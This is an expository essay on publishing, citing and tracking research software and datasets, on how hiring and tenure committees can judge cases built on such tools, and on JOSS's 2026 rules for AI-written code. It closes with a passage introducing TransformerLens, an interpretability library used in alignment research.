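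The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) has a software track for machine-learning algorithms, toolboxes and languages for scientific computing. The track's page, *Machine Learning Open Source Software*, lists 2026 papers, including one on CLASSIX, a library that sorts data into groups. JMLR asks for a description of up to four pages and a link to public code. Reviewers consider the software's novelty and its impact on machine learning, so a tool for measuring leaves would probably not fit.

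The third option is a conference, such as NeurIPS, whose Evaluations and Datasets track takes software that helps people evaluate AI systems. The main track may suit other tools, since *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists infrastructure for machine-learning systems among its topics. But NeurIPS asks for new and original research in that track, so a library with a new way of splitting training across many chips would probably have a better chance than a careful implementation of known methods.

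| | JOSS | JMLR software track | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Research software in any field | Machine-learning software | Evaluation tools, or new research on infrastructure |
| Paper | Short, with set sections | Up to four pages | Full conference paper |
| New idea | Not required | Counts in its favour | Usually needed |
| When to submit | Any time after six months in public | Any time | Once a year, in May |

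JOSS is the obvious choice for the crop group. Someone with a machine-learning library who wants a faculty job in computing would probably do better with JMLR or NeurIPS, because more people on the hiring committee will know those venues.

A software project can sometimes produce more than one paper. The Journal of Open Source Software has accepted software papers alongside separate papers on the underlying method or a scientific application, as long as the software itself took substantial effort. It has also reviewed major additions to existing packages, which could give a developer a second paper. However, users may then cite only one of the two.

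### The letter to NeurIPS

In 2023 Joseph Suarez wrote an open letter titled "Rejecting Libraries Hamstrings AI Progress" to the organisers of what was then the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track. Suarez worked on Neural MMO, a simulated world in which many AI agents learn at once by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *In Support of Libraries as AI Research* (2023), a post by one of Suarez's collaborators, quotes the letter's main passages.

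Suarez argued that AI research depends on software libraries as well as on algorithms, data and hardware. He considered poor software the biggest obstacle to reinforcement learning research on harder tasks. He thought software gave universities a chance to compete with companies that have far more computing power, since many interesting problems in the field need only one graphics processor. In his view, universities were wasting this chance because developers "have to fight to publish years worth of work".

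The letter asked NeurIPS to add "open-source libraries and tools that enable or accelerate ML research" to the track's call for papers. NeurIPS (2024) added exactly those words the following year, and NeurIPS (2025) kept them.

They disappeared in 2026, when NeurIPS renamed the track. NeurIPS now welcomes tools that improve how researchers make or interpret claims about AI systems. Benchmarking tools and environments for reinforcement learning are still on the track's list of topics, so Neural MMO itself would qualify. A faster library for training the agents inside it probably wouldn't, unless its authors could show that it improved evaluation. The list isn't exhaustive, so they could still submit the library, but none of the examples NeurIPS gives to help authors choose a track is a software library.

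The 2026 call therefore meets only part of the letter's request, and less of it than the previous two calls did. The narrower scope can be defended, since conference reviewers working to a fixed deadline can't easily judge whether a large library is well built, and JOSS and JMLR already review software. But many committees that hire machine-learning researchers look for NeurIPS papers, which neither journal can provide.

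### Principles for citing software and data

In 2016 Smith, Katz and Niemeyer published six principles for citing software, together with a working group of FORCE11, an organisation that tries to improve scholarly publishing:

- **Importance:** Authors should cite software in the reference list, as they would a paper.
- **Credit:** The citation should give credit to everyone who contributed to the software.
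- **Unique identification:** It should include an identifier that computers can read and that belongs to nothing else.
- **Persistence:** The identifier and the description attached to it should outlast the software.
- **Accessibility:** The citation should help readers find the software and its documentation.
- **Specificity:** It should identify the version that the authors used.

The software principles closely follow the eight principles for data that FORCE11 published in 2014. Under the data principles, authors should also cite data whenever a claim relies on it, and citation methods should work across different fields. A weakness of both sets is that they are voluntary.

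Versions matter more for software because it changes more often. A program can give a different answer after an update, and its contributors change too. But datasets also change. If the crop group corrects a tenth of its disease labels, a later study that cites only the group's NeurIPS paper leaves readers unsure which labels the study used.

### Making a release citable

*A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (Broekgaarden, Van-Lane and colleagues, 2026) turns the principles into steps. The first is to get a digital object identifier (DOI), the kind of permanent label that journals give papers. Researchers usually get one from Zenodo, a free archive supported by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo accepts both code and data, and can automatically archive each new release from GitHub.

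Zenodo issues two kinds of DOI. A version DOI refers to one release, such as version 2.1, while a concept DOI refers to the software as a whole. Users should cite the version they ran. A web address is a poor substitute for a DOI because the page's owner can move or rename it.

The next step is to add a text file named CITATION.cff to the main folder of the code. It lists the title, authors, version, release date and DOI in a format that programs can read. GitHub then displays a "Cite this repository" button that lets users copy a finished reference.

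Zenodo's automatic GitHub integration issues a DOI only after archiving a release, so the citation file inside that release can't contain it. The simplest solution is to put the concept DOI in the file. Developers who want the release's own DOI there can use a tool such as Codefair, which reserves it in advance.

The crop group should also use its README, the introductory page that most users see first, to tell people what to cite, ideally both the software paper and the release. The software needs an open-source licence too, because people can cite unlicensed software but by default have no legal right to reuse it.

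Broekgaarden and colleagues suggest that users list all the software behind a result and cite whatever contributed meaningfully to it. A plant scientist might cite the leaf library and the statistics package used for the analysis, but not the operating system or text editor.

### Tracking use

Citation databases find only some of a tool's users. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a report from a NASA-funded workshop, describes astronomy's main database as good at handling software. Google Scholar, Scopus and similar services mainly cover articles and handle software less well.

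Searching the full text of papers finds more users, but automated searches make many mistakes. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) describes a collection of about 19 million software mentions that a language model extracted from biomedical papers. The collection links only about one mention in six to a code repository. When Druskat and others (2024) checked samples of extracted mentions by hand, between 23% and 46% weren't software, and about 65% of the automatic links led to the wrong program.

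Developers should therefore keep their own list of papers that mention their software. Once or twice a year, the crop group could search for the library's name and record each paper that names it, and whether the authors ran it, extended it or only mentioned it. Download counts can supplement the list but are harder to interpret. The list will also show how many users leave the library out of their references.

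### Mentions that never become citations

In the best-known study of how often this happens, Howison and Bullard (2016) read 90 biology articles and found 286 mentions of software. About a third of the articles mentioned none, according to Mockus's summary. Many mentions gave only the software's name in the text, which citation databases don't count.

*A multi-level analysis of data quality for formal software citation* (Schindler, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) compares that study with three later ones. A formal citation here means an entry in the reference list.

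| Study | Mentions with a formal citation | Formal citations to an article | Formal citations to the software itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howison and Bullard (2016) | 44% | 84% | 11% |
| Schindler and others (2021) | 16% | – | – |
| Du and others (2022) | 18% | 89% | 8% |
| Schindler and others (2022) | 25% | – | – |

Van-Lane and colleagues give a range of 31% to 43% for the 2016 study instead of 44%, but by either figure most mentions had no formal citation. The later figures are lower, at 16% to 25%. The studies covered different papers and used different methods, so the drop doesn't prove that citation habits got worse. Software use also varies between fields, from 0.2 mentions per article in economics to about 31 in bioinformatics.

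If the rates that Du and others found applied to 1,000 mentions of a library, about 180 would include a formal citation. Of these, 160 would cite an article and only about 14 would cite the software itself. The true loss of credit is probably larger, because none of these studies can count software use that a paper never mentions. The figures may not apply to datasets, which the studies leave out.

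Druskat and others found that software citation practice was no better than in 2015, and that more than half of all software mentions gave only the name. *The software space of science* (2026) concludes that reforms have improved credit for software only marginally.

Developers are partly responsible, since only 18% of the packages in Howison and Bullard's sample asked users for a citation. This is the easiest part of the problem to fix because a citation file takes a few minutes to write.

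Other people can't cite code that its authors never release. Van-Lane and colleagues report figures from the Public Library of Science showing that, in 2025, 17% of its papers shared code and another 30% came from authors who wrote code but didn't share it. So only a little over a third of the papers with new code made it available.

Van-Lane and colleagues think journal editors could change citation habits fastest, because they can refuse a paper until its references are complete. They also suggest that the preprint server arXiv could flag papers that name a program in the text but not in the references. Both ideas are plausible but untested, and the workshop report calls its proposals hypotheses.

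### Citing the paper or the version

When people cite software formally, they usually cite a paper about it. Mockus reports that, in the references Schindler and colleagues examined, about 70% of software citations were to a software article and 22% were to the software itself. A citation to the article rarely shows which version the researchers used. Direct citations are better, but a third of them didn't identify the exact code.

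For career credit, however, a citation to the article may be worth more, because it counts towards the h-index and every major database can handle it. Direct citations to software often go missing. Mockus reports that, of the direct citations Schindler and colleagues checked, Semantic Scholar, a large free database of papers, dropped 23% and recorded wrong details for about 16% of the rest, so only about 65% were recorded correctly.

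A user who follows the 2016 principles exactly and cites only the release could therefore leave its developers with less credit. Citing the paper as well avoids this, because it gives the paper's authors a citation that committees will see. The release citation shows which version produced the result and who had worked on the software by then.

Asking for too many different citations can also obscure how often software is cited. Mockus cites a study of lme4, a popular statistics package for R, which found that users had cited more than ten different items for it in over a hundred inconsistent forms. No single item accounted for more than about half of the citations, so a committee member who looked up only one would have seriously underestimated how often the package was cited. Developers can reduce this problem by making the same citation request on their website, in the README and in the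 citation file.

### Uncited dependencies

Researchers use much of the software behind their results only indirectly. The crop group's library might use an image-processing package, which in turn uses NumPy. These packages are called dependencies because the library needs them to run. A plant scientist who uses the library may not know they exist.

According to Mockus, Howison and Herbsleb (2011) interviewed people about the software behind three papers in physics, structural biology and microbiology, and found that essential packages often went uncited. One was SBGrid, a collection of programs that served more than 140 laboratories.

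Mockus also describes a study of biomedical software by Brown and others (2024), which measured how much other packages depended on each package. The R package isoband was in roughly the top 1%, yet no paper in their data mentioned it. Two others in that group, vctrs and withr, had two mentions each. By contrast, GSVA and MAST, which biologists use directly to analyse their data, had between 2,000 and 3,000 mentions but ranked below the median as dependencies.

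Mockus tested the relationship more widely by linking public code repositories to papers. Packages that many others depended on had hardly more citations than the rest. The correlation between dependents and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when Mockus matched repositories to the papers that named them, and 0.13 when Mockus used the DOIs that repositories listed for themselves. Mockus warns that links between papers and code are too sparse for a firm conclusion, but neither result gives the maintainer of a low-level package much reason to expect citations.

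Citing every dependency isn't practical, since a single analysis can rely on hundreds. Van-Lane and colleagues recommend citing the main packages the researcher used directly, plus any dependency that played a distinctive part in the result. The rest can go in an environment file, which lists the exact version of every package so others can recreate the set-up. This rule is sensible for reproducing results, but packages like isoband get no credit because citation databases don't count environment files.

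Some tools make it easier to cite software packages along with their dependencies. DueCredit can identify the recommended citations for both, and the Software Citation Station, a website for astronomers, adds dependencies automatically.

### Maintainers who arrive later

As with BLAST and EEGLAB, citations to a software paper don't credit maintainers who join after it is published. Broekgaarden and colleagues advise developers to review the software's own author list at every release. They suggest listing people who contributed design, documentation, testing or long-term maintenance as well as code, and including people when in doubt.

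This is fair, but it helps only if people cite the release. Suppose someone takes over the leaf library after its paper appears and joins the author list for version 2.0. If users cite software the way the authors studied by Du and others did, 1,000 mentions of the new version will bring the original authors about 160 citations and the new maintainer about 14. The databases may not record some of those 14.

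A new software paper would help the maintainer much more. JOSS may publish several papers about the same software as it goes through major versions, each with its own authors and DOI. As with BLAST, the original authors have little reason to welcome this, so new maintainers should agree on terms with them before taking over. They could ask for a new paper after, say, a major version or two years of maintenance, and for the README to recommend citing that paper from then on.

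### Transitive credit

In 2014 Daniel Katz, who co-wrote the software citation principles, proposed transitive credit, a way to credit dependencies without asking users to cite them. The creators of every paper, dataset and program would publish a list of the people and products that contributed to it and give each a percentage, with the percentages adding up to 100.

For example, suppose a paper assigns 25% of its credit to a library and the rest to its authors. The library assigns 20% of its credit to a dependency and 80% to its developers.

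| Who receives credit | Calculation | Share of the paper's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the paper | 100% − 25% | 75% |
| Developers of the library | 25% × 80% | 20% |
| The dependency | 25% × 20% | 5% |

If 400 papers used the library on the same terms, the dependency would receive as much credit as 20 whole papers, even if nobody cited it. A dependency can also receive credit by more than one route. If another 10% of the paper's credit went to a second library, whose developers passed 30% of that to the same dependency, the dependency would receive 3% more, or 8% in total. In general, one multiplies the percentages along each route and adds the results.

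The scheme hasn't caught on, for several likely reasons. The first is that the percentages are arbitrary. Nobody can measure whether a library deserves 25% or 10% of the credit for a paper, but choosing 10% instead of 25% would cut the dependency's share from 5% to 2%.

Authors would also have a reason to be stingy with credit. Ordinary citations take no credit away from them, whether they cite ten works or fifty. Under transitive credit, they would lose every percentage point they gave to a library. Coauthors would have to agree on their own shares too, which could start arguments that most research groups would rather avoid.

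The scheme also needs nearly everyone to take part. If the library's developers never publish their percentages, no credit reaches the dependency. Databases would have to store and update all these lists, when some can't yet record a simple software citation correctly. Even if that worked, a tenure committee would have to decide what 20 papers' worth of credit means for someone who may not have written any of those papers.

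Katz coauthored both 2026 guides to software citation, and neither recommends that researchers assign percentages of credit. The guides' advice to cite the most important dependencies directly is less complete than transitive credit, but one author can follow it without waiting for others.

### AI-written code

Before 2026, JOSS used the amount of work in a package as a rough test of whether it deserved a paper, with a minimum of about three months of one person's time. Editors looked at the number of commits, authors and lines of code. They usually flagged packages with fewer than 1,000 lines, and they rejected those with fewer than 300 without review.

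These numbers became much less useful once AI systems could write whole programs. Smith (2026) observed in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that code that once took three months to write could now take three days or even three hours. JOSS had already adopted a temporary rule that let editors turn away software that appeared to be mostly AI-written. In January 2026, it replaced its test of effort with new criteria.

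JOSS now accepts AI-written code, but authors must show what people contributed. The paper must explain the main design choices and give evidence that other researchers use the software or soon will. It must also disclose any use of AI, name the systems and versions, describe what they were used for, and confirm that people checked the output and made the main design decisions. If the disclosure is incomplete or false, JOSS may reject the submission or report the author to their employer. Reviewers may use AI to help them understand the code, but must make their own judgements.

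Other groups that review research software have taken a similar approach. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), which covers R packages, asks people to disclose where they used AI but doesn't aim to restrict its use. It also warns that a reviewer might skip tests an author had labelled as AI-written. pyOpenSci, which reviews Python packages, doesn't want its volunteers to be the first people to read generated code.

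The new JOSS rules are better than the old ones because they put more weight on how useful the software is. A short program that fifty groups rely on is worth more than a long one that nobody runs, and this was true before AI. However, the requirement for six months of public history still partly tests effort. It can exclude a useful tool that someone wrote with AI in a week, until the tool has been public long enough.

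The requirement also affects researchers who don't use AI. In vmagnin's Fortran forum thread, *Journal of Open Source Software: scope change*, one person replied that good software would meet most of the new criteria anyway, but that the rule on development history could be a barrier for academic projects. Many academics keep their code private until they publish the results. The change also affected some authors who had already submitted, because JOSS applied the new rules to every paper still waiting for review.

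Anyone else who judges software by lines or commits faces the same problem, because an AI agent can add 10,000 lines in an afternoon or split one change into twenty commits. The agent's share is hard to subtract because much of it isn't clearly labelled. Mockus describes a 2026 census by Khosravani and Mockus that used several methods to find 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in public repositories. Searching only for the agent's official account would have found 3% of them. The census would still miss code that people copied from a chatbot and committed under their own names.

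A long commit history is somewhat better evidence, because it takes months to build. But someone who plans ahead can have an agent add a little every week. Agents can also write bug reports and propose changes, so even an active project page may not show that people use the software. Papers by independent groups that relied on the software are harder to fake.

Developers should keep notes on their use of AI as they work, because JOSS asks exactly where they used each tool and this is hard to reconstruct a year later. They should also record why they chose one design over another, since JOSS now asks for this too and the reasons may not be clear from the code alone.

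## Making and judging a hiring or tenure case built on tools and data

Someone who has published a library and tracked its users still has to persuade a committee that this work justifies hiring them or granting them tenure. In computing, committees can get advice from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, labs and companies. Amato and colleagues wrote its latest guidance, published in September 2025, mainly for committees and department heads, but also for junior researchers who need to explain their work.

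### What the 2025 guidance means for builders

Amato and colleagues accept that building a tool can be research. The contributions they recognise include engineering work that uses a computational artefact to do something nobody could do before. Because users often fail to cite tools, committees may consider downloads, numbers of users, scores from open-source systems, and patents or licences. This helps a candidate whose library has many users but few citations.

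Amato and colleagues doubt that any number can capture an artefact's impact, and they want experts to judge its quality. Expert review helps a candidate whose tool is essential to forty labs, or is so deep inside other software that nobody cites it. It is risky for a candidate whose letter writers have never used the tool, because they may judge the list of papers instead.

They also warn that a person can write valuable, widely downloaded software and "not make any significant intellectual contribution". A candidate therefore has to identify what is new in the software rather than rely on its popularity. A sceptical committee member could quote this warning against almost any library, because most libraries consist largely of known methods.

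The guidance counts managing open-source code and data repositories as service, alongside work such as reviewing papers and organising conferences. Amato and colleagues mean this as praise and call the repositories critical infrastructure, but service usually counts for less than research in a tenure decision. *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work* (2019), a study of promotion documents, describes service as an undervalued part of academic careers. Many departments only expect service to be adequate, so extra service can't make up for missing papers. An assistant professor who spends one day a week on repository upkeep for six years puts more than a year of work into the category least likely to win tenure.

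Under this guidance, fixing 300 bugs in a library is service, but redesigning the same library to handle images too large for any one computer could be an engineering contribution. Candidates should describe work like the redesign under research and explain what it made possible.

### How the advice has changed since 1999

The warning about popular software is much older than the 2025 guidance. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman gave it in almost the same words, and explained it more fully, in a 1999 CRA memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. They wrote that developers at companies such as IBM and Microsoft produced popular new software every day without going beyond the state of the art, and that any competent programmer could have achieved something similar.

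The test in the 1999 memo came from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. A new fact about nature is a contribution however small, but anyone can write a new program, so its author has to show that it is better than what came before. Under the memo, committees should therefore establish that the candidate's own idea produced the claimed benefit, and how much difference that benefit made to the field.

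The 1999 memo was more favorable to builders in other ways. It treated software as a research idea in working form, and argued that letting colleagues use the software conveys the idea better than a journal article does. It also suggested asking collaborators, competitors and users for letters because they know the work best, while allowing for their bias. The 2025 guidance still recommends letters from researchers in industry and government, but doesn't mention users.

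In 2015 the CRA recommended judging tenure candidates on their three to five most important publications, which could include systems and other artefacts. For hiring, it suggested considering the top one or two publications. Its committee had interviewed more than 75 heads of computing departments and industrial groups. This limit is the CRA's most useful recommendation for someone with one major library and few papers, because a long publication list no longer gives a rival much advantage. The 2025 guidance has a looser version, in which departments send letter writers representative publications and artefacts.

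A candidate with a sceptical dean might do better to cite the short memo for university leaders that Amato and colleagues published in July 2025. It lists open-source software, datasets and benchmarks among the "high-impact mechanisms" for sharing research and omits the warning about popular software.

Universities do not have to follow any of this advice, but some departments use it to argue for better rules. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria*, for example, quotes the 1999 memo to support separate promotion criteria for computer science.

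### What promotion documents mention

Committees have to follow their own university's rules, which mention software far more often than data. *Opportunities for review, promotion, and tenure reform* (McKiernan, Alperin and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study of more than 800 documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. The ranges in the table reflect differences between types of university.

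| Output | Share of universities that mention it |
|---|---|
| Articles, books and conference papers | Over 90% |
| Software | 36–65% |
| Preprints | 5–23% |
| Data | 6–16% |

Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues (2024) report in *Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* that 37 of the 57 research-intensive universities in that sample mentioned software and only 9 mentioned data. These counts match the top of each range.

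Software and datasets may get little credit even when a university's rules mention them. McKiernan and colleagues found that the documents often made clear that these outputs would count for less than traditional ones. Puebla and colleagues say journal publications almost always outweigh them in practice, and blame the division of academic work into scholarship and service. But a committee can give credit for software that its rules never mention. McKiernan's team began its project in 2016, so some universities have probably changed their rules since.

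Results elsewhere are similar or worse. *Do German university medical centres promote robust and transparent research* found mentions of sharing data, code or protocols in one set of PhD regulations (3%), and in none of the rules for tenure or for the habilitation, a German qualification for becoming a professor. Even in software engineering, according to *A Vision on Open Science for the Evolution of Software Engineering Research* (2024), hiring and promotion committees rarely consider artefacts, and the main reward for sharing a good one is a badge on the paper.

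Application forms can matter as much as the rules. In Lim and colleagues' worldwide sample, 72% of policies included detailed forms with points-based systems. If a form has no line for software, a code library may earn no points. Patents appear in 63% of the policies, a slightly higher share than publication counts, but people who give their code away seldom have a patent to list. New assistant professors should therefore get the form in their first year and ask the head of department in writing where a code library would go on it.

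### Whether reforms have changed decisions

The best-known attempt to change these rules is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), released in 2013 by the American Society for Cell Biology and others. It asks universities to stop judging researchers by the journals they publish in, and to consider the value of all their outputs, including software and data. More than 600 organisations had signed it by March 2016, according to *How open science helps researchers succeed*. Members of a newer European group, the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), commit to recognising a wider range of research roles, including that of software engineer.

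Signing has not led most institutions to rewrite their rules on software. In a worldwide search for relevant policies, described in *Institutional Policy Pathways for Supporting Research Software*, Barker, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that many institutions mentioned software in policies on licensing or open science, but few made it a substantial part of how they assess researchers. The search may have missed policies that aren't public. Barker and colleagues also cite a more encouraging survey by Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutions, in which 10 of the 16 organisations that responded counted open-source software, code and tools when assessing researchers' records. However, the sample is small, and the answers don't show how much weight software got.

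A few institutions count datasets or software in academic evaluation, or have considered doing so. *Making data count in academic evaluation* (Chodacki and Lieggi, 2025) reports that the University of Virginia's School of Data Science added datasets to its tenure guidelines. The University of Maryland added data and software to its departmental review criteria. Barker and colleagues describe a proposal at Monash University's business school to treat high-quality open-source software as a research output.

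These are changes to written criteria, and neither source reports that anyone won tenure because of them. Any effect would be hard to detect in one department. If a department decides two tenure cases a year and one candidate in ten relies mainly on software, it will have one such case every five years on average. A useful study would have to pool cases from many departments and compare similar candidates before and after the criteria changed.

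Narrative CVs replace some of the usual list of publications with short written accounts of what a person has contributed. UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, uses one that covers new tools and methods as well as new knowledge. Applicants who build software can use it to explain why a library mattered, which a publication list can't do. But the format also rewards people who write well about themselves, and reviewers can still look up an applicant's h-index. There is still little evidence from direct comparisons, which funders could produce by giving two panels the same applicants, one with narrative CVs and one with ordinary ones, and comparing whom they choose.

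In 2013, the US National Science Foundation renamed the "publications" section of applicants' biographical sketches "products", so that they could list software and datasets beside papers. Reviewers could still give this work as little weight as they liked. The foundation rejected the NumPy grant six years later, but one rejection can't show how the change affected thousands of other applications. A better test would compare how applicants with similar papers, with and without major software, fared before and after 2013.

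UK universities have a financial reason to value software. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment, helps determine how about £2 billion a year of public research funding is divided. Under the final rules in REF 2029 (2026), panels must assess all forms of output on an equal basis. Code and datasets are eligible, and each department submits 2.5 outputs for every full-time member of research staff, according to the University of York's *REF 2029 condensed guidance*. Outputs and an explanatory statement together make up 55% of a department's result, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Contribution to Knowledge and understanding*.

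A department with 40 such staff would therefore submit 100 outputs. An excellent software library could be one of them and would account for about half a percent of the department's result, as much as an excellent paper. This gives the department a reason to value the library, but it helps the author's promotion only indirectly, because REF 2029 no longer ties outputs to individual staff. Universities also choose what to submit, and a cautious manager may still prefer a paper. Submissions are due in November 2028, so it is too early to know how many will include software.

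### A model case

Suppose an assistant professor of computing, who led the work on the crop group's leaf library, is applying for tenure. She has eight papers, while colleagues at the same stage have about twenty. All the figures in this example are invented.

She could begin by writing that she created a popular library with 1.2 million downloads a year. This invites the CRA's objection that popular software may contain nothing new. A better opening would be:

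> Plant scientists used to retrain their disease-measuring software for every new camera. I devised a way to correct for differences in colour and lighting, so a model trained on photographs from one camera works on those from others. On photographs from 12 farms, this correction reduced the average error from 19% to 8%. The library makes the method available to people who don't program.

This version identifies an idea, the problem it solved and the size of the improvement, as requested in the 1999 memo. Her research statement should then cite the paper in which she tested the method. She should choose that paper, the library and two or three other publications as her most important work, and ask the department to send all of them to the letter writers.

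The committee should check whether the idea was new and her own. One member can compare the method with earlier work on colour correction, and a letter writer who specialises in computer vision can assess how difficult the problem was. If she had only packaged somebody else's published method, the library might still be very useful, but the claim in her statement would be false. She would then need to claim something else, such as a design that made the method fast enough to run on a phone.

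### Checking downloads

Download counts are easy to find but can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, a review of 49 sources on how to measure research software, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) explain that three kinds of automatic activity can dominate the total. Mirrors copy whole collections of packages to other servers, test systems may reinstall a package every time a programmer changes some code, and installing one package automatically installs every other package it depends on.

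PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, publishes logs that identify which program made each download and flag many automated tests. The candidate can use them to break down her total:

| Downloads of the leaf library in one year | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 1,200,000 |
| Made by mirrors and other bots | −250,000 |
| Flagged as automated tests | −700,000 |
| Probably installed with another package | −200,000 |
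| Remaining | 50,000 |

The logs don't record whether someone chose the library or got it with another package, so she has to estimate the fourth figure. A popular program for analysing drone images depends on her library and had about 200,000 downloads of its own, excluding mirrors and tests. Its users benefit from her work, so she should name the program in her case and explain what it uses her library for, but she shouldn't count those users as people who chose the library.

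The committee can conclude from the remaining 50,000 downloads that people are using the library, but not how many. A lab that reinstalls it every night on 20 machines produces 7,300 downloads a year, so seven such labs could account for all 50,000. Some test systems also go unflagged, so their downloads stay in the count.

Other public counts have similar faults. Barker and colleagues note that people may star a GitHub project to bookmark it or thank its developers. Some projects have bought stars. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues expect AI to make several such measures, including commits, easier to inflate, but say nobody has yet established by how much. They recommend reporting named users and the projects that depend on the software alongside raw downloads.

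### Checking use in research

The candidate's best evidence of use is the list of papers she has kept since the library came out. Of the 240 papers on the list, 70 only mention the library. In the other 170, the authors ran or extended it. She or another of the library's developers is an author of 45 of those 170, which leaves 125 papers by independent researchers.

Instead of reading all 125 papers, one committee member could draw 20 at random and check whether the authors used the library to produce a result. If they did in 18 of the papers, the best estimate for the whole list is about 112. Because the sample is small, the true number could be as low as about 85, but that would still be strong evidence. If they did in only 8, the committee should ask her to explain how she made the list before trusting anything else in the file.

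She should also describe two or three of these studies in detail, because 125 routine uses could matter less than one important discovery that depended on the library. For example, one group might have used the library to find a new strain of leaf rust two weeks before inspectors would have. The committee can ask that group how much the library contributed.

### Choosing letter writers

For a case like this, the committee could ask for five letters, the upper end of what Amato and colleagues recommend. Two could come from computer-vision researchers who can judge the idea, and one from the developer of a rival tool. The other two could come from a plant scientist and a government or company researcher who have used the library.

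Candidates naturally suggest satisfied users, so the committee should choose at least one user itself from the list of independent papers. It should ask users what they did before the library existed, what they would do without it and how much time or accuracy they would lose. A plant scientist can answer these questions well but probably can't tell whether the method was new to computing. The rival developer can judge that and is also likely to know the library's weaknesses, but the committee should remember that the rival competes with the candidate for users.

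If university rules allow letters only from professors, the department can put statements from other users in the file as supporting evidence. Puebla and colleagues suggest that requests for letters ask specifically about data and software and explain that the university values them. Otherwise a writer may assume that only papers matter. Writers also need access to the software and enough time to try it, since its speed and ease of use are hard to judge from a paper.

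### Working out the candidate's share

Shared code makes it hard to tell who deserves the credit. The candidate should describe her part of each kind of work, including work that leaves no trace in the code:

| Work | Candidate's part | Other people's part |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-correction method | Devised it and designed the tests | A student took the test photographs |
| First version of the library | Wrote about 80% of the code | A postdoc wrote the rest |
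| Current version | Wrote about 30% and approves major changes | Two students and eleven outside contributors wrote the rest |
| Manual and user support | Wrote the manual and answers half the questions | The postdoc answers the other half |

Her share of the code fell from 80% to 30% because other people joined, which is usually a sign of a healthy project. A committee that looked only at the latest version would underestimate her contribution. The percentages are also rough, because lines of code differ greatly in difficulty and an AI system may have written some of them. She should explain where she used AI and which design decisions were hers.

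The committee can ask the postdoc and one outside contributor to confirm the table. It should ask them privately, since the postdoc may need a reference from the candidate. It can also read the early design discussions on GitHub, where the candidate and the others argued over how the method should work. If the postdoc invented the colour correction, the candidate could still claim credit for leading the project, but her main claim would fail.

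Puebla and colleagues recommend appointing at least one committee member to assess the software and data, or bringing in someone from another university if nobody has the expertise. This person could install the library, check the sample of papers and contact the contributors in two or three days, which is little work for a decision about a permanent job.

If the checks succeed, she has a good case for tenure as a researcher, despite having fewer than half as many papers as her colleagues. She had a new idea, showed that it worked and turned it into something that many independent groups rely on. Maintaining the library also counts in her favour, but most committees wouldn't grant tenure for that alone.

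### Cases built on data, and first jobs

A case built on a dataset needs the same parts, but the contribution is different. If she had led the crop group's photograph collection instead, she might argue that earlier collections showed only badly diseased leaves, so models trained on them missed early infections. Her contribution could include deciding which leaves to photograph and designing a way for pathologists to resolve disagreements over labels. The committee could ask an independent pathologist to check a random sample of the labels.

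Download counts for datasets need cleaning too. Puebla and colleagues recommend counts that follow the COUNTER Code of Practice, a standard that excludes visits by bots and repeated clicks on the same link. Low counts may be misleading for medical records and other restricted data, where the number of approved applications for access is a better guide. Candidates should explain why they restricted access and what they did to share as much as possible.

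People applying for a first faculty job have had less time to attract users, and a hiring committee may have to choose among many applicants before it asks anyone for details. Applicants who have built a software library should therefore explain its new idea near the start of the research statement, and say so if the library is one of their two best pieces of work. Puebla and colleagues want job adverts to invite applicants to list software and data, and Chodacki and Lieggi describe a free CV template with space for both. Departments that want to hire people who build software and datasets should use a similar template, because applicants otherwise have to guess whether a library will help them or make them look unfocused.

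### Research, service or a separate track

People who agree that builders deserve more credit still disagree about whether to count artefacts as research. Those who would count them can point to the computer mouse. The chair of the committee behind the National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994) asked about 20 computer scientists whether a faculty member should "get tenure for inventing the mouse". The report considered the mouse a research success because its ideas fundamentally improved how people use computers. A committee that gave credit only for a paper about the mouse would be judging the description instead of the invention. McKiernan and colleagues argue that public software and datasets can be worth as much as journal articles, or more, especially when many people use them.

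There is a good case for counting software upkeep as service. Like editing a journal, it is work that everyone in the field needs someone to do but that rarely produces a new idea. Counting it as service lets maintainers describe routine work honestly, without exaggerating its novelty to present it as research. But departments give service little weight. A department could fix this by treating the upkeep of a widely used software library as equal to a major editorship, and by reducing the maintainer's teaching or committee work to make time for it.

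Supporters of a separate track argue that upkeep is skilled, full-time work, and that professors are often poorly placed to do it or judge it. Engineers on a career ladder like the one Cosden and colleagues designed at Princeton can be promoted for upkeep without presenting it as research. Users may also be safer with a team of permanent engineers than with one professor, who could lose interest after getting tenure. But this does nothing for an assistant professor who has already built an important tool, as critics of such posts point out.

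The best choice depends more on the work than on the type of output. The leaf library's colour correction should count as research because it solved a problem other researchers had been unable to solve. Answering users' questions is service, and deserves more weight than it usually gets. If the library grows to need someone full time, the university should create an engineering post for it. Some work will still be hard to classify, such as a redesign that makes the library ten times faster using mostly known techniques. A committee can settle those cases by asking expert users whether a competent programmer could have done the same.

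## Staffing and funding the tools of alignment research

Much alignment infrastructure began outside universities, so it had no university to create an engineering post for it, and its upkeep depends on whoever will pay for it or do it for free. The history of TransformerLens shows that upkeep can be precarious even for a popular library.

### TransformerLens

Researchers use TransformerLens for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms a trained AI model has learned. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps before it produces the next word. The library can record the activations at any step and change them while the model runs. For example, a researcher can copy activations from a run about the Eiffel Tower into a run about the Colosseum. If the model then places the Colosseum in Paris, the copied activations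 probably carried information about location.

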